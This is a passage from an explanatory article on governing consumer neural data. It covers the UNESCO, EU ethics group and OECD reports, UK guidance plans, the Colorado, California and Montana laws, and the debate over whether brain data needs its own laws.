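In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. It calls for explicit consent and transparency, advises against non-therapeutic use in children, and warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity. Governments can use the Recommendation when they write laws, but it isn't binding, so customers can't enforce it against EEG companies.

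The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, a September 2026 statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, instead urges policymakers to look beyond individuals' data to the whole system of devices, data pipelines, models, cloud services and business practices. This approach fits brain foundation models well, since they can affect people who never contributed a recording. The group, which advises the European Commission, acknowledges that many of the capabilities it worries about are still unevenly developed.

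In October 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a paper on governing neurodata that includes a study of 16 companies in six countries. LaCasse's *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues* quotes Jared Genser, a researcher on the 2024 review of 30 companies, on the most striking result, which is that the companies reported dealing with medical device regulators but almost none reported contact with data protection authorities. The sample is small and includes some companies that work in medicine, so it can't establish how the headband industry behaves. But the result is consistent with policies like Emotiv's, which in July 2025 classed EEG as non-personal data. A data protection authority would very likely have challenged that classification.

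The OECD's recommendations include classifying neurodata more clearly, clarifying the responsibilities of companies that handle it on behalf of others, setting common technical standards and increasing international cooperation. Most of the companies in the study also wanted more clarity about how to classify neurodata and how medical device, AI and privacy rules fit together.

The UK may be the first to provide some of that detail. Robert McCombe of the Information Commission, the country's data protection regulator, said it aims to open a public consultation on neurodata privacy guidance in early 2027. The final guidance will come later and will explain existing law rather than create new duties.

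### Whether brain data needs its own laws

Supporters of special laws argue that consent works badly for brain recordings because headband wearers can't choose which parts of their brain activity to reveal, as they could by skipping a question on a health questionnaire. In the findings attached to its 2024 act, the Colorado General Assembly says users are unlikely to understand how much companies can decode from their data now or in the future. Cathy Kipp, who sponsored the act, told KFF Health News that she worried about what companies could read five years from now in recordings made today.

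Older legal categories also leave gaps. Whether HIPAA applies depends on who holds the data, and biometric rules often depend on whether anyone uses the data for identification. A law that names neural data can cover a sleep recording without fitting it into either category. In Connecticut, naming neural data also brings very small companies under the general privacy law, which probably matters more to customers than the definition itself.

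Critics reply that the special laws protect the wrong thing. In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, Solove (2026) considers protection for neural data necessary but far from sufficient, because companies can learn so much about mental activity from other data. The maker of the sleep-tracking ring, for example, may reach the same conclusions as a headband company while facing fewer restrictions. The Neurorights Foundation sponsored the California bill, but its medical director, Sean Pauzauskie, acknowledged to KFF Health News that the Colorado, California and Montana laws aim to protect neural data, not to regulate the algorithms or AI that use it.

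The case for relying on existing law is strongest in the EU. Kiesow Cortez cites a European Parliament study warning that new rights could unintentionally narrow established ones or create legal gaps. The study favored risk assessments, better public communication and perhaps new technical standards. The case is much weaker in Texas, where the general privacy law may not apply to a small headband maker.

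In the worked example, the general rules about purpose protect customers better than the definitions of neural data do. California's regulations and the GDPR both require the company to justify a new use of old data, whether or not the data comes from the brain. Colorado's special definition lets the company argue that the opt-in requirement does not apply. A legislature could combine the two approaches by classifying neural data as sensitive and requiring separate consent for any use beyond the product the customer bought. California's SB 44, which was pending in October 2025, would have gone further. It would have allowed companies that sell brain-computer interfaces to use neural data only for the purpose for which they collected it, and required them to delete it afterward.

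Political support for strict limits on companies is uncertain even in California. The state's Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed the 2024 neural data bill unless legislators amended it. In 2026, the governor vetoed a ban on selling several kinds of sensitive data, calling it "a step too far", according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*.

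DWT describes a more radical alternative, in which courts or legislators would treat neurotechnology companies as fiduciaries. Like a lawyer or a trustee, the company would have to act in its customers' interests even if its terms allowed otherwise, so customers would no longer have to read policies to protect themselves. The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen object that a technology company can't be loyal to both its users and its shareholders when their interests conflict. A headband company would face that conflict if a drug company offered to license a model trained on the headband users' sleep data.
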